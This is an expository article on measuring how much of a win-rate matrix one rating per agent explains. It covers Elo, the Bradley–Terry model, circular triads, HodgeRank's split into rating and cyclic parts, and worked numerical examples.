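# Measuring cycles in win-rate matrices: how much of agents' results one rating explains

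## What does a single rating claim about who beats whom?

A rating system uses the results of contests between pairs of competitors to give each competitor one number, with a higher number meaning a stronger competitor. The best known is Elo, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed in 1959. Chess still uses it, and according to *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024), so do Go, football, Scrabble and esports such as League of Legends, sometimes in a modified form. Machine-learning researchers rate their own systems the same way, from game-playing programs to language models whose answers people compare two at a time. Below, "agent" means any of these competitors, human or not.

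Ratings are attractive because they summarize many results in a few numbers. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so twenty ratings stand in for 190 results. This loses little information when one number per agent can closely reproduce the results, but it can lose all of it otherwise. In rock-paper-scissors, each option beats one of the others and loses to the other, and no way of numbering the three options reproduces that.

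### Win rates and log-odds

The results go into a win-rate matrix, a table whose entry in row i, column j is the probability p_ij that agent i beats agent j. Suppose that A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time:

| Win rate of | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

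If we ignore draws, one of the two agents has to win, so p_ij and p_ji add up to 1 and the lower half of the table can be computed from the upper half.

Rating systems do their arithmetic on log-odds rather than on win rates. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so a 70% win rate means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. The natural logarithm of that is 0.85. Log-odds are zero for an even match, positive for the favourite and negative for the underdog. They also stretch the scale near certainty: going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while going from 89% to 99% adds 2.50. (A win rate of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, a nuisance with small samples.) Replacing every win rate with its log-odds gives the log-odds matrix:

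| Log-odds of | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.85 | −0.41 |
| B | −0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.41 | −0.85 | 0 |

The matrix is antisymmetric, meaning that each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. Swapping the two agents turns p into 1−p, which inverts the fraction p/(1−p) and so changes the sign of its logarithm. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) bases its analysis of how to compare agents on this property.

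### The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo update

The standard model behind ratings says that the log-odds of i beating j equal the difference between their ratings:

log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = r_i − r_j

This is the Bradley–Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 to every rating changes no prediction. Elo ratings follow the same formula on a different scale, where each 400 points of difference multiplies the odds of winning by ten. On that scale, a player who beats another 70% of the time is 147 points ahead.

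Fitting the model to a finished table of results is a routine statistical job. Elo's contribution was a way of doing it game by game. Before a game, the current ratings give a predicted probability p̂ that i will beat j. Afterwards the rating of i changes by

K × (S − p̂)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the rating of j changes by the same amount in the other direction. K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move, traditionally 16 or 32. With K at 16, the winner of a game between equals gains 8 points. A favourite who is 200 points ahead has a predicted win rate of 76%, and so gains only 3.8 points by winning but drops 12.2 by losing. Ratings stop drifting once wins arrive at the predicted rate.

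The update rule is a standard fitting procedure. S − p̂ is the slope of the logarithm of the result's predicted probability as the rating of i varies, so each update takes a small step towards ratings that would have made the observed result more likely. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, therefore describe Elo as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size. The ratings keep fluctuating because the step size never shrinks, but Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti proved that, for a version of Elo with a cap on the ratings, the time-averaged ratings come close to the true ratings with high probability.

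That proof assumes the Bradley–Terry model, so there must be true ratings for Elo to find. *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) questions whether the true win probabilities are a function of the ratings at all. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee that does not need the model. As long as the ratings stay bounded or grow slowly, Elo's predicted win rates are right on average for every player who appears often enough, even if an adversary chooses the results. But the average is over all of a player's games, so errors against different opponents can cancel out.

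Under the Bradley–Terry model, the win rates for two pairs can determine the win rate for a third. The rating gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. These gaps are log-odds, so adding them multiplies the odds. If A beats B at odds of 7 to 3 and B beats C at the same odds, the model predicts that A beats C at odds of 49 to 9, or 84% of the time, even if A and C have never played. In the table above, A wins 40% of its games against C.

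With more agents, the rating model constrains a larger share of the win-rate table. Twenty agents form 190 pairs but have only 19 independent rating differences, so 19 of the predicted win rates determine the other 171.

### Additive, transitive, cyclic

A log-odds matrix is additive when some set of ratings reproduces every entry as r_i minus r_j. Balduzzi and colleagues give a test that does not require finding the ratings. For every choice of three agents, the log-odds of i over j, of j over k and of k over i must sum to zero. If they do, ratings are easy to construct by giving one agent, say C, a rating of zero and every other agent its log-odds against C. The zero sums guarantee that these ratings also reproduce the remaining entries. Win rates of 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 84% for A over C pass this test, up to rounding.

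Hamilton and colleagues also state this test in terms of probabilities. If each pair in a triple plays once and the matrix is additive, the loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is exactly as likely as the reverse loop. In the example table, the two probabilities are 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.294 and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.036, a ratio of about eight to one. The logarithm of that ratio is 2.10, which equals the sum of the three log-odds around the loop.

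Many results fail this test but still rank the agents consistently. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time, the order is still A, B, C. These results are transitive, because each agent usually beats those ranked below it. They are not additive, because the model predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, and the log-odds around the loop sum to 1.29 instead of zero.

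*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) sets out the usual grades of transitivity between a bare ordering and full additivity. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time. Moderate transitivity requires at least 60%, the smaller of the two given rates, and strong transitivity requires at least 80%, the larger. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the rate at 85.7%. From here on, "transitive" without a qualifier means weakly transitive.

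*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) uses a family of three-player games to show how large the gap between transitive and additive games is. Player 1 beats both of the others at the same rate, and player 2 beats player 3. Every such game is transitive, but none is additive with finite ratings. Player 1's equal results would force players 2 and 3 to have equal ratings, yet player 2 must be rated higher because it beats player 3. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel think, as their title suggests, that real games are usually transitive but not additive.

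The example table belongs to neither class. A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. This is a cycle, a loop of agents in which each beats the next more than half the time. No ratings can get every favourite right in a cycle, whatever formula connects ratings to win rates, because A would need a higher rating than B, B than C, and C than A.

### A cyclic component is not a cycle

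Any log-odds matrix can be split into a rating component, which is the additive matrix closest to it in squared distance, and a cyclic component, which is the remainder. The name "cyclic" can mislead, because this component can be large even when the results contain no cycle.

Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, have a three-item example that makes the difference exact. Read as log-odds, it starts from additive results in which A leads B by 1, B leads C by 1, and A therefore leads C by 2. To these it adds a pure rock-paper-scissors pattern of strength β: the log-odds of A over B, of B over C and of C over A each go up by β. In win rates, a few values of β look like this:

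| Strength β of the cyclic pattern | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | The results are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 88% | additive |
| 0.25 | 78% | 78% | 85% | strongly transitive, not additive |
| 1 | 88% | 88% | 73% | weakly transitive, not additive |
| 3 | 98% | 98% | 27% | a cycle |

Across the four rows, the rating component stays the same while the cyclic component grows. Strong transitivity breaks down at β = 0.5, but A remains favoured over C until β = 2, where the two are even. At β = 2, the squared entries of the cyclic component (2, 2 and −2) add up to 12, and those of the rating component (1, 1 and 2) add up to 6. The cyclic component therefore makes up two thirds of the matrix by squared size, even though no cycle has appeared yet.

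Whether agents form a cycle depends only on the signs of the log-odds, which show the favourite in each pair, while the cyclic component also depends on their sizes. Every cycle produces a non-zero cyclic component, because log-odds that are all positive around a loop cannot sum to zero, but the component can also be non-zero without a cycle. If a table has no cycles, the agents therefore have a consistent order, but ratings may not predict their win rates.

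### Counting circular triads

The oldest measure of inconsistency in paired comparisons counts cycles. In *On the method of paired comparisons*, Kendall and Babington Smith (1940) considered judges who compare objects two at a time. A judge who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has produced a circular triad, and the more circular triads a judge produces, the less we can trust a ranking drawn from that judge's choices. We can apply the same measure to agents by treating the agent that won more often in each pair as the preferred one.

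Nobody has to inspect the triples one at a time. With n agents, and with s_i standing for the number of opponents that agent i beats, the number of circular triads is

T = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i−1)/2

The first term is the number of triples. In a non-circular triple, exactly one agent beats both of the others. Agent i does this in one triple for every pair of opponents it beats, so the sum counts the non-circular triples, and subtracting it leaves the circular ones.

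For example, a group of five agents could contain the cycle of A, B and C, plus D, which beats all three, and E, which loses to all three but beats D. A, B and C then have two wins each, D has three and E has one. There are 10 triples and the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 6, so T is 10 − 6 = 4. The four cycles are the original one and, for each of A, B and C, one with D and E.

Kendall and Babington Smith also derived the largest possible number of circular triads, which is n(n²−1)/24 when n is odd and n(n²−4)/24 when n is even. Dividing T by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives their coefficient of consistency, which runs from 0 to 1. Five agents can form at most five circular triads, so the coefficient here is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The meaning of a given coefficient depends on the number of agents. If coin tosses decide every pair, a quarter of all triples are circular on average,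 which gives an average coefficient of 0.5 for five agents and 0.03 for a hundred.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, applied the coefficient to language models deciding which of two households should get housing help first, or which of two emergency patients should come first. They recommend it because it needs only the list of who beat whom, without a statistical model or optimisation.

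What the count leaves out is the margin of victory. C could beat A in 51% of their games or in 99%, and the example table would have one circular triad either way. Worse, the transitive results with win rates of 70%, 70% and 60% get a perfect coefficient of 1, although the Bradley–Terry model misses one of them by 24 percentage points. Pokharel and colleagues describe a coefficient near 1 as a sign that cyclic structure is negligible, and for data with margins that is wrong. Okahara and colleagues add that the number of triads need not even rise as results move further from transitivity. (Draws are a smaller problem. The 1940 count has no place for them, but *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends it to cover them.)

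Discarding the margins loses a lot of information. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and planted two overlapping cyclic triads. The triad count detected the cycles in 7.8% of runs. A version that adds up the margins around each triple detected them in 49.6%, and a test that fits the best ratings to all the data and measures what they fail to explain detected them in 81.8%. The simulation used numerical scores with bell-shaped errors, not wins and losses, so the exact figures will not carry over to win-rate matrices, but the gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

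*Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) argued that a ranking should come with a "certificate of reliability", which is the size of what the best ratings leave unexplained. The test that did best builds on this idea. It compares the unexplained part with the whole matrix to measure what fraction of the results the ratings account for, rather than only whether cycles exist.

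## How is a win-rate matrix split into a rating part and a cyclic part?

Jiang and colleagues' HodgeRank method finds the ratings that best fit a set of results and measures what those ratings leave unexplained. It is named after Hodge theory, a branch of geometry that, in its simplest form, splits a flow into a part that runs downhill and a part that circulates. In HodgeRank, the ratings correspond to heights, and the part of the results that no ratings can explain corresponds to the circulation.

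### Results as flows on a comparison graph

The comparison graph has a point for each agent and a link between every two agents that have played each other. The value on each link is f_ij, the log-odds that agent i beats agent j. Swapping the two agents flips the sign (f_ji = −f_ij), so each link has a size and a direction.

A link also has a weight w_ij, usually the number of games between the two agents, so that pairs with many games count for more. Jiang and colleagues leave this choice open, so an analyst can give more weight to pairs they consider more important. Two agents that have never met have no link, rather than a link with a flow of zero, which would mean an even match.

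HodgeRank borrows three operations from the mathematics of fluids. The gradient turns a set of ratings into a flow:

(grad r)_ij = r_i − r_j

A log-odds matrix is additive exactly when it is the gradient of some ratings. (Jiang and colleagues write the difference the other way round, because their entry ij measures the preference for j over i.)

The divergence turns a flow into one number per agent:

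(div f)_i = Σ_j w_ij f_ij

This is the sum of the agent's log-odds against each opponent, weighted by the number of games they played. It is positive if the agent does better than even overall.

The curl gives one number for every triangle of agents that have all played each other:

(curl f)_ijk = f_ij + f_jk + f_ki

The curl is the sum around a loop that tests whether a matrix is additive. The curl of a gradient is always zero because each rating enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For example, Jiang and colleagues took the logarithms of the exchange rates between seven currencies on one day in 2007 and found a curl of zero on every triangle, up to rounding. If it were not zero, a trader could make money by changing dollars into yen, yen into euros and euros back into dollars. Such trading keeps exchange rates consistent, but no similar process acts on win rates.

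### The least-squares problem

HodgeRank picks the ratings that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ over links of w_ij × (f_ij − (r_i − r_j))²

Each term is the squared error that the ratings make on one pair, times the weight of that pair. At the minimum, the slope of the sum with respect to each rating is zero, which gives one equation per agent:

Σ_j w_ij (r_i − r_j) = Σ_j w_ij f_ij

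The right-hand side is the divergence of the data at agent i, and the left-hand side is the divergence of the rating component. The fitted ratings therefore reproduce every agent's weighted total of log-odds, even when they get individual pairs wrong. (Elo matches totals of win rates instead, so its ratings can differ from these.)

These equations are linear, and the time needed to solve them grows at most with the cube of the number of agents. If the comparison graph is connected, the solution is unique except that we can add the same constant to every rating. The usual convention fixes this constant by making the ratings sum to zero. If the agents fall into two groups that never played each other, the results can't determine how one group's ratings compare with the other's.

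### Why the squared sizes add up

The cyclic component is c_ij = f_ij − (r_i − r_j). The data and the rating component have the same divergence at every agent, so c has zero divergence at every agent. This means that an agent's gains over some opponents in the cyclic component are balanced by its losses to others.

*The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) calls a set of results "favorite free" if each agent is equally likely to beat all its opponents, in one game each, or lose to all of them. Nobody can then profit on average by betting on one agent against all the others. With equal weights, the cyclic component is always favorite free.

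Zero divergence also makes the two components orthogonal, the general form of perpendicular. Multiplying them link by link and adding up the products gives

Σ over links of w_ij (r_i − r_j) c_ij = Σ_i r_i (Σ_j w_ij c_ij) = 0

The first step regroups the terms by rating. On the link between i and j, the rating r_i multiplies c_ij, and r_j multiplies −c_ij, which equals c_ji. The coefficients of r_i sum to the divergence of c at agent i, which is zero.

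For orthogonal parts, Pythagoras's theorem holds:

Σ w_ij f_ij² = Σ w_ij (r_i − r_j)² + Σ w_ij c_ij²

The squared size of the results is the sum of the squared sizes of the rating component and the cyclic component. The cyclic share is the squared size of the cyclic component divided by that of the results, so it lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 when ratings reproduce every entry and 1 when the best-fitting ratings are all equal.

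Jiang and colleagues call the cyclic share the cyclicity ratio. Strang and colleagues divide the sizes without squaring them, so their figures are the square roots of cyclic shares. For example, a value of 0.5 on their measure is a cyclic share of 25%.

The cyclic component can be defined directly, not only as what remains after fitting ratings. Strang and colleagues list six ways to define the split, all with the same result. One of them first fits the best purely cyclic flow to the data, then treats the remainder as the rating component.

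### When every pair has played equally often

With equal weights and no missing pairs, there is no system of equations to solve. If every weight is 1 and the ratings sum to zero, the left-hand side of agent i's equation is n × r_i, so

r_i = (1/n) Σ_j f_ij

Each rating is the average of the agent's row in the log-odds matrix, including the zero on the diagonal. Substituting these averages into the definition of c gives an equally simple formula for the cyclic component:

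c_ij = (1/n) Σ_k (f_ij + f_jk + f_ki)

On each link, the cyclic part is the sum of the curls of all triangles containing that link, divided by the number of agents. Balduzzi and colleagues call this the rotation of the flow.

Jiang and colleagues point out that the row averages extend the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked lower on a ballot. They also share its best-known weakness, which is that an agent can beat every other agent and still not rank first. If A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time, the ratings are 0.13 for A, 1.46 for B and −1.60 for C. B ranks first because of its large margin over C, even though A is the favourite against B.

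Kemeny's rule, which picks the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons, would put A first. But finding that order is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast in all cases as the number of agents grows. Kemeny's rule also ignores the margins, so it can't be used to measure how much of their size a rating explains.

### How many dimensions each part has

The n ratings contain n−1 free numbers, since only their differences matter. Joining n agents into a connected graph takes at least n−1 links, and a connected graph with only that many has no loops. Each further link closes a loop and adds one dimension to the cyclic component. With E links, the cyclic component therefore has E − n + 1 dimensions. When all pairs have played, this is (n−1)(n−2)/2.

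| Agents | Pairs | Dimensions of the rating component | Dimensions of the cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 20 | 190 | 19 | 171 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 4,851 |

These counts say how much room each component has, not how large it is. Twenty agents that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly have a cyclic share of zero, despite the 171 dimensions available for cycles. (Random error spreads over all the dimensions, so noise alone gives a large table a large cyclic share.)

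In a knock-out tournament, each match eliminates one player, so n players meet in n−1 pairings, and these form no loop. An inconsistency can appear only in a loop, so some set of ratings fits all the results exactly and the cyclic share is zero. This is true even if each match is a long series of games with a well-measured win rate.

### The three-agent table worked through

In the example table at the start, the win rates around the loop from A to B to C and back to A are 70%, 70% and 60%. The corresponding log-odds are 0.847, 0.847 and 0.405.

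The row averages are (0.847 − 0.405)/3 = 0.147 for A, (−0.847 + 0.847)/3 = 0 for B and (0.405 − 0.847)/3 = −0.147 for C. The only triangle has a curl of 2.100, so the cyclic component of each link is a third of this, 0.700.

| | Log-odds | Rating component | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.700 |
| B over C | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.700 |
| C over A | 0.405 | −0.295 | 0.700 |
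| Sum around the loop | 2.100 | 0 | 2.100 |
| Sum of squares | 1.600 | 0.130 | 1.470 |

The squares add up as they should, and the cyclic share is 1.470/1.600, or about 92%. Under the ratings alone, A would beat B 54% of the time, B would beat C 54%, and A would beat C 57%. The favourite is right in the first two pairings, but by much too small a margin, and wrong in the third. The cyclic component alone gives a rock-paper-scissors pattern in which each agent beats the next 67% of the time.

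Now suppose that A wins 60% of its games against C instead of 40%. Only the sign of that link's log-odds changes, so the squares still add up to 1.600. But the sum around the loop falls to 1.29, which lowers the cyclic component to 0.43 on each link and the cyclic share to 35%. The ratings spread out to 0.42, 0 and −0.42. The results are now transitive, but about a third of the total squared log-odds is still not explained by one rating per agent.

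### What a given share says about cycles

For three agents with equal weights, a cyclic share above two thirds proves that a cycle exists, a share below one third rules one out, and a share in between is compatible with either. The share is the square of the sum of the three log-odds around the loop, divided by three times the sum of their squares. In a cycle, all three log-odds have the same sign, so the share is above one third, which it approaches when one result is far more lopsided than the other two. Without a cycle, the share is at most two thirds, which it reaches when A beats B and B beats C by the same margin while A and C are even.

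The upper limit disappears as the number of agents grows. Suppose ten agents stand in a fixed order, and each beats the next one down by a clear margin but beats everyone further down only slightly more than half the time. This table has no cycles, but its cyclic share is about 98%, because only the first and last agents have row averages noticeably different from zero. For n such agents, the share is close to 1 − 2/(n(n−1)). In a large table, a high cyclic share therefore means that rating differences predict the margins badly, and finding out whether the agents also form cycles takes a separate check.

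The share also doesn't measure how strong the results are overall. Strang and colleagues compare a loop in which each of three agents beats the next 99% of the time with a loop in which each does so 51% of the time. Both have a cyclic share of 100%, even though the first is a strong rock-paper-scissors game and the second is close to three coin tosses. The size of the cyclic component, which is the square root of its summed squares, is 7.96 in the first loop and 0.07 in the second. This size is therefore worth reporting next to the share.

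The number of games each pair plays can affect the cyclic share as much as the win rates do. In the three-agent table, suppose that A and B have played 100 games, B and C have played 100, and A and C only 10, with the same win rates as before. The weighted fit now depends mostly on the first two pairs. The ratings become 0.67, 0 and −0.67, and they predict that A beats C 79% of the time, when the actual rate is 40%. This 39-point error falls on the pair with the least weight, so the cyclic share drops from 92% to 25%.

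Weighting each pair by its number of games makes sense for predicting the next game under the same schedule. Equal weights are easier to interpret when describing the agents themselves, provided every pair has enough games for a usable win rate.

### Missing pairs: curl and harmonic parts

When every pair has played, checking the triangles is enough to show whether all loops sum to zero. If all the curls are zero, longer loops also sum to zero, because we can cut any longer loop into triangles. When pairs are missing, we may not be able to cut some loops this way, so they can have nonzero sums even if every curl is zero.

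The smallest example of a cycle without a triangle has four agents that have played only in a square: A against B, B against C, C against D, and D against A. In Strang and colleagues' version, each agent beats the next 99% of the time. That is log-odds of 4.6 per pairing, or 18.4 summed around the square. Every agent gains 4.6 against one opponent and loses 4.6 to the other, so the ratings are all equal and the cyclic share is 100%. There is no curl to compute, because curl is measured around triangles.

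To cover such cases, Jiang and colleagues split the cyclic component again into two orthogonal parts. The curl part is the inconsistency that triangles can account for. The harmonic part has zero curl on every triangle and appears only around longer loops. Their own illustration has six agents, with every triangle summing to zero while the loop through all six does not. The full split is then

results = rating component + curl part + harmonic part

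and the squared sizes of the three parts add up to that of the results.

Adding one pairing can turn a harmonic part into a curl part without changing the existing results. If A and C also play each other in the square, their link divides it into the triangles ABC and ACD. The curls of these two triangles, taken in the same direction, add up to the old sum of 18.4 whatever the result between A and C, because that link is counted once in each direction and cancels out. The harmonic part is then zero, and the inconsistency around the square counts as curl.

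This makes it hard to accept one of Jiang and colleagues' interpretations of the two parts. They suggest that a large curl part with a small harmonic part roughly means that the order of closely ranked items is unreliable, while the order of items far apart can be trusted. In their example, diners disagree about whether hamburgers are better than hot dogs, and whether caviar is better than truffles, but nearly all prefer caviar and truffles to hamburgers and hot dogs.

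A triangle, however, is local only in the sense that it has three links, and these can connect the best, middle and worst agents in the table. When all pairs have played, the harmonic part is always zero, even if the bottom agent regularly beats the top one. A zero harmonic part therefore does not show that agents usually beat those ranked far below them.

Strang and colleagues see no fundamental difference between cycles on triangles and cycles on longer loops, and they define the curl on loops of any length. This is simpler for measuring how much one rating explains, since the cyclic share includes both kinds of cycle anyway. It also takes less computation, because the ratings and the cyclic share need only one unknown per agent. Separating the curl part from the harmonic part needs one unknown per triangle, and a hundred agents can form 161,700 triangles.

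The harmonic part may also be rare. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem on random graphs which implies that loops of the required kind are unlikely when links are very sparse or dense. Comparisons can be dense even when most ratings are missing. In the film ratings that Netflix released for a prediction contest, 99% of the possible customer ratings are missing, but for all but 0.22% of the pairs of films, at least one customer had rated both.

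### The Netflix test

Jiang and colleagues tried HodgeRank on a small part of those data. Average film scores had drifted over the 74 months of records, so averages from early and later years were not comparable. They picked six films with visible drift, three with falling scores and three with rising scores. To cancel the drift, they compared two films using only ratings from customers who had rated both in the same month. All six films were linked to each other, so there was no harmonic part.

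They put three kinds of numbers on the links and obtained a cyclic share for each:

| Numbers on the links | Cyclic share |
|---|---|
| Average difference in stars | 0.77% |
| Average logarithm of the ratio of stars | 1.15% |
| Share of customers preferring one film minus share preferring the other | 0.30% |

On all three scales, one number per film explained about 99% or more of the comparisons. The researchers left out log-odds, which gave poor results, and saw no reason to expect a logarithmic scale to suit these data.

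To find pairs whose order might be unreliable, Jiang and colleagues used the relative curl, which is the curl of a triangle divided by three times the rating gap between two of its corners. A value above 1 means that the circulation in that triangle is larger than the gap. Only two values exceeded 1 (3.6 and 4.1), and both concerned the order of *Witness* and *October Sky*. The films also swapped places between scales, which Jiang and colleagues took as confirmation that their order was unreliable.

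The finding is sound but less remarkable than it may seem, because the large relative curl mostly reflects a near-tie between the two ratings, which were 0.217 and 0.213 on the scale of star differences. Relative curl is divided by the gap between the ratings, and a gap that small makes almost any curl look large.

The test also shows that the scale with the lowest cyclic share need not give the best ranking. Jiang and colleagues preferred the third scale because its share was smallest, but it puts three of the fifteen pairs of films in the wrong order, judged against their reference ranking from an independent collection of film reviews. The scale of star differences has more than twice the cyclic share and gets only two pairs wrong. With six films this may be chance, but the share only measures how well ratings fit the numbers on the links, not whether those numbers were the right ones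 to use.

### How the answer depends on the scale

The least-squares split works for any antisymmetric matrix. The main alternative to log-odds is the win-rate difference p_ij − p_ji, which ranges from −1 for certain defeat to 1 for certain victory.

For moderate win rates, using win-rate differences instead of log-odds hardly changes the cyclic share. In the three-agent table, the differences around the loop are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which give a cyclic share of 93%, compared with 92% for log-odds. The shares are close because log-odds near 50% are about twice the win-rate difference, and multiplying every entry by the same constant does not change the share.

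The log-odds and win-rate-difference scales diverge as win rates approach 0% or 100%. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time. Results that match this exactly have a cyclic share of zero on the log-odds scale. As win-rate differences, the same results are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.98. Additive ratings would require the third difference to be 1.6, but no difference can exceed 1, so the cyclic share on this scale is 6%.

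The effect grows with the number of agents. Suppose n agents are strictly ordered and the stronger one always wins. These results contain no cycles, but the cyclic share of the win-rate differences is still (n−2)/(3n), which is 11% for three agents, 30% for twenty, and close to a third for very many. Part of the "cyclic" component on this scale comes from the ceiling at 1. Log-odds have no ceiling and match the formula behind Elo, so they are better for measuring how well an Elo-type rating can fit.

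A practical drawback of log-odds is that they are infinite for win rates of 0 and 1. Strang and colleagues assume that no such win rate occurs, but real tables do contain them, and not only between very unequal opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues report a cycle among two versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and another program, Zen. The first version beat the second 70% of the time, the second beat Zen 100% of the time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time.

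The usual correction for a perfect record adds half a win and half a loss to the pair before computing the odds. Ten wins in 10 games then give odds of 10.5 to 0.5, or log-odds of 3.0, while 100 wins in 100 games give log-odds of 5.3. With equal weights on the three pairs, the cyclic share is 61% in the first case and 49% in the second. As the assumed win rate approaches 1, the share falls towards one third, because a single huge entry dominates the sum of squares and the ratings can account for two thirds of that sum. A single perfect record can therefore change the share by many percentage points, depending on a correction that the data do not determine. Win-rate differences need no correction, and on that scale the share is 71%.

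If each pair has met only once, every win rate is 0 or 1, and log-odds are of little use. A column from the American Mathematical Society (2012) introduces HodgeRank with three college football games from 2010. Texas Tech lost 45–6 to Oklahoma but won 24–17 against Missouri, which in turn defeated Oklahoma by 36 points to 27. If only wins and losses count, the three teams get equal ratings and the cyclic share is 100%. If the points margins of 39, 7 and 9 are used instead, Oklahoma gets a rating of 10, Missouri 0.7 and Texas Tech −10.7, and the cyclic share falls to 61%. The teams still form a cycle, but the ratings now explain the other 39%.

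## What do Elo ratings report when one number does not fit?

If each pair of options in rock-paper-scissors meets equally often, every option wins half of its games, so Elo gives all three the same rating. Equal ratings predict a 50% win rate in every match, but the true rates are 0% and 100%. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that Elo has no predictive power in this game. Elo ratings always settle where they predict each player's total wins correctly, even if the prediction for every single match is wrong, and here they correctly predict that each option wins half of its games overall.

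### Where the ratings settle

Let q_ij be the fraction of all games that agents i and j play against each other. Together, these fractions form the schedule. With ratings measured in log-odds (one unit is 174 Elo points), a game changes the rating of agent i on average by

K × Σ_j q_ij × (p_ij − σ(r_i − r_j))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a win rate. The ratings stop moving on average when this sum is zero for every agent:

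Σ_j q_ij p_ij = Σ_j q_ij σ(r_i − r_j)

The left-hand side is the agent's actual share of wins under the schedule, and the right-hand side is the share its rating predicts. Ratings that satisfy this equation for all agents are Elo's fixed point. K drops out, so it doesn't affect the fixed point. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to a finished table by maximum likelihood gives the same equations.

In the three-agent table from the start, A wins 1.1 games on average when it plays B and C once each. B wins 1.0 and C wins 0.9. If all pairs play equally often, Elo settles at 0.134 for A, 0 for B and −0.134 for C, or 23 points between neighbours:

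| | Actual | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 53% |
| B beats C | 70% | 53% |
| A beats C | 40% | 57% |
| A's wins in two games | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| B's wins in two games | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C's wins in two games | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Many win-rate tables have the same totals and therefore the same ratings. Three agents get equal ratings whether each beats the next in a loop 99% of the time, each does so 51% of the time, or every game is a coin toss.

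Live ratings fluctuate around the fixed point. According to *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (2026), doubling K halves the number of games the ratings need to reach it but doubles the variance of the fluctuation. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti add that the ratings are slightly biased even when the Bradley–Terry model holds, although the predicted chance that a player wins its next match is unbiased.

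### Win totals and log-odds totals

HodgeRank also matches totals, but of log-odds instead of wins. Both methods recover the true ratings when a table is additive, but they generally give different ratings when it has a cyclic component. In the three-agent table, HodgeRank gives A a rating of 0.147, and Elo gives it 0.134.

The gap is small here because the win rates are moderate. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proved that near even odds the two sets of ratings differ only by an error of third order in the log-odds, so halving all the log-odds cuts the difference to about an eighth. For small x, σ(x) is almost the straight line 1/2 + x/4, and if it were exactly straight, matching win rates and matching log-odds would give the same ratings.

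Elo and HodgeRank can order agents differently when some results are lopsided. Suppose B beats A 60% of the time and C 85% of the time, while A beats C 99% of the time. If each pair plays once, B wins 1.45 games on average and A wins 1.39, so Elo puts B ahead by 18 points. HodgeRank puts A ahead by 119 points because it uses log-odds, where the difference between beating C 85% and 99% of the time is 2.86, although it is only 0.14 wins per game. Elo's order is better here because B is the favourite against both opponents.

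Xing also shows how much the cyclic component worsens predictions. We can score a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual result, so lower is better. When win rates are near 50%, the best ratings score worse than the true win rates by about one eighth of the average squared cyclic component. For the three-agent table, this estimate is 0.061 and the actual gap is 0.057. Predicting 50% every time would score 0.062 worse than the true win rates, so Elo achieves only about 7% of the possible improvement over that prediction. The rating component makes up a similar share of the table, 8% by squared size. For moderate win rates, the cyclic share is therefore roughly the share of the possible improvement that Elo misses.

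### The same win rates, three different rankings

Rock, paper and scissors get equal Elo ratings only if each pair plays the same number of games. If rock plays scissors twice as often as the other pairs play, rock wins two thirds of its games and is rated 73 points above paper. Elo then predicts that rock beats paper 60% of the time, although rock always loses to paper.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, proved that such dependence is unavoidable. Their argument needs a fixed point that exists and is unique, up to adding a constant to all ratings. They also prove that there is one whenever the schedule is connected, meaning that a chain of opponents links any two agents. (For the ratings to be finite, no agent or group of agents can have a perfect record against the rest.)

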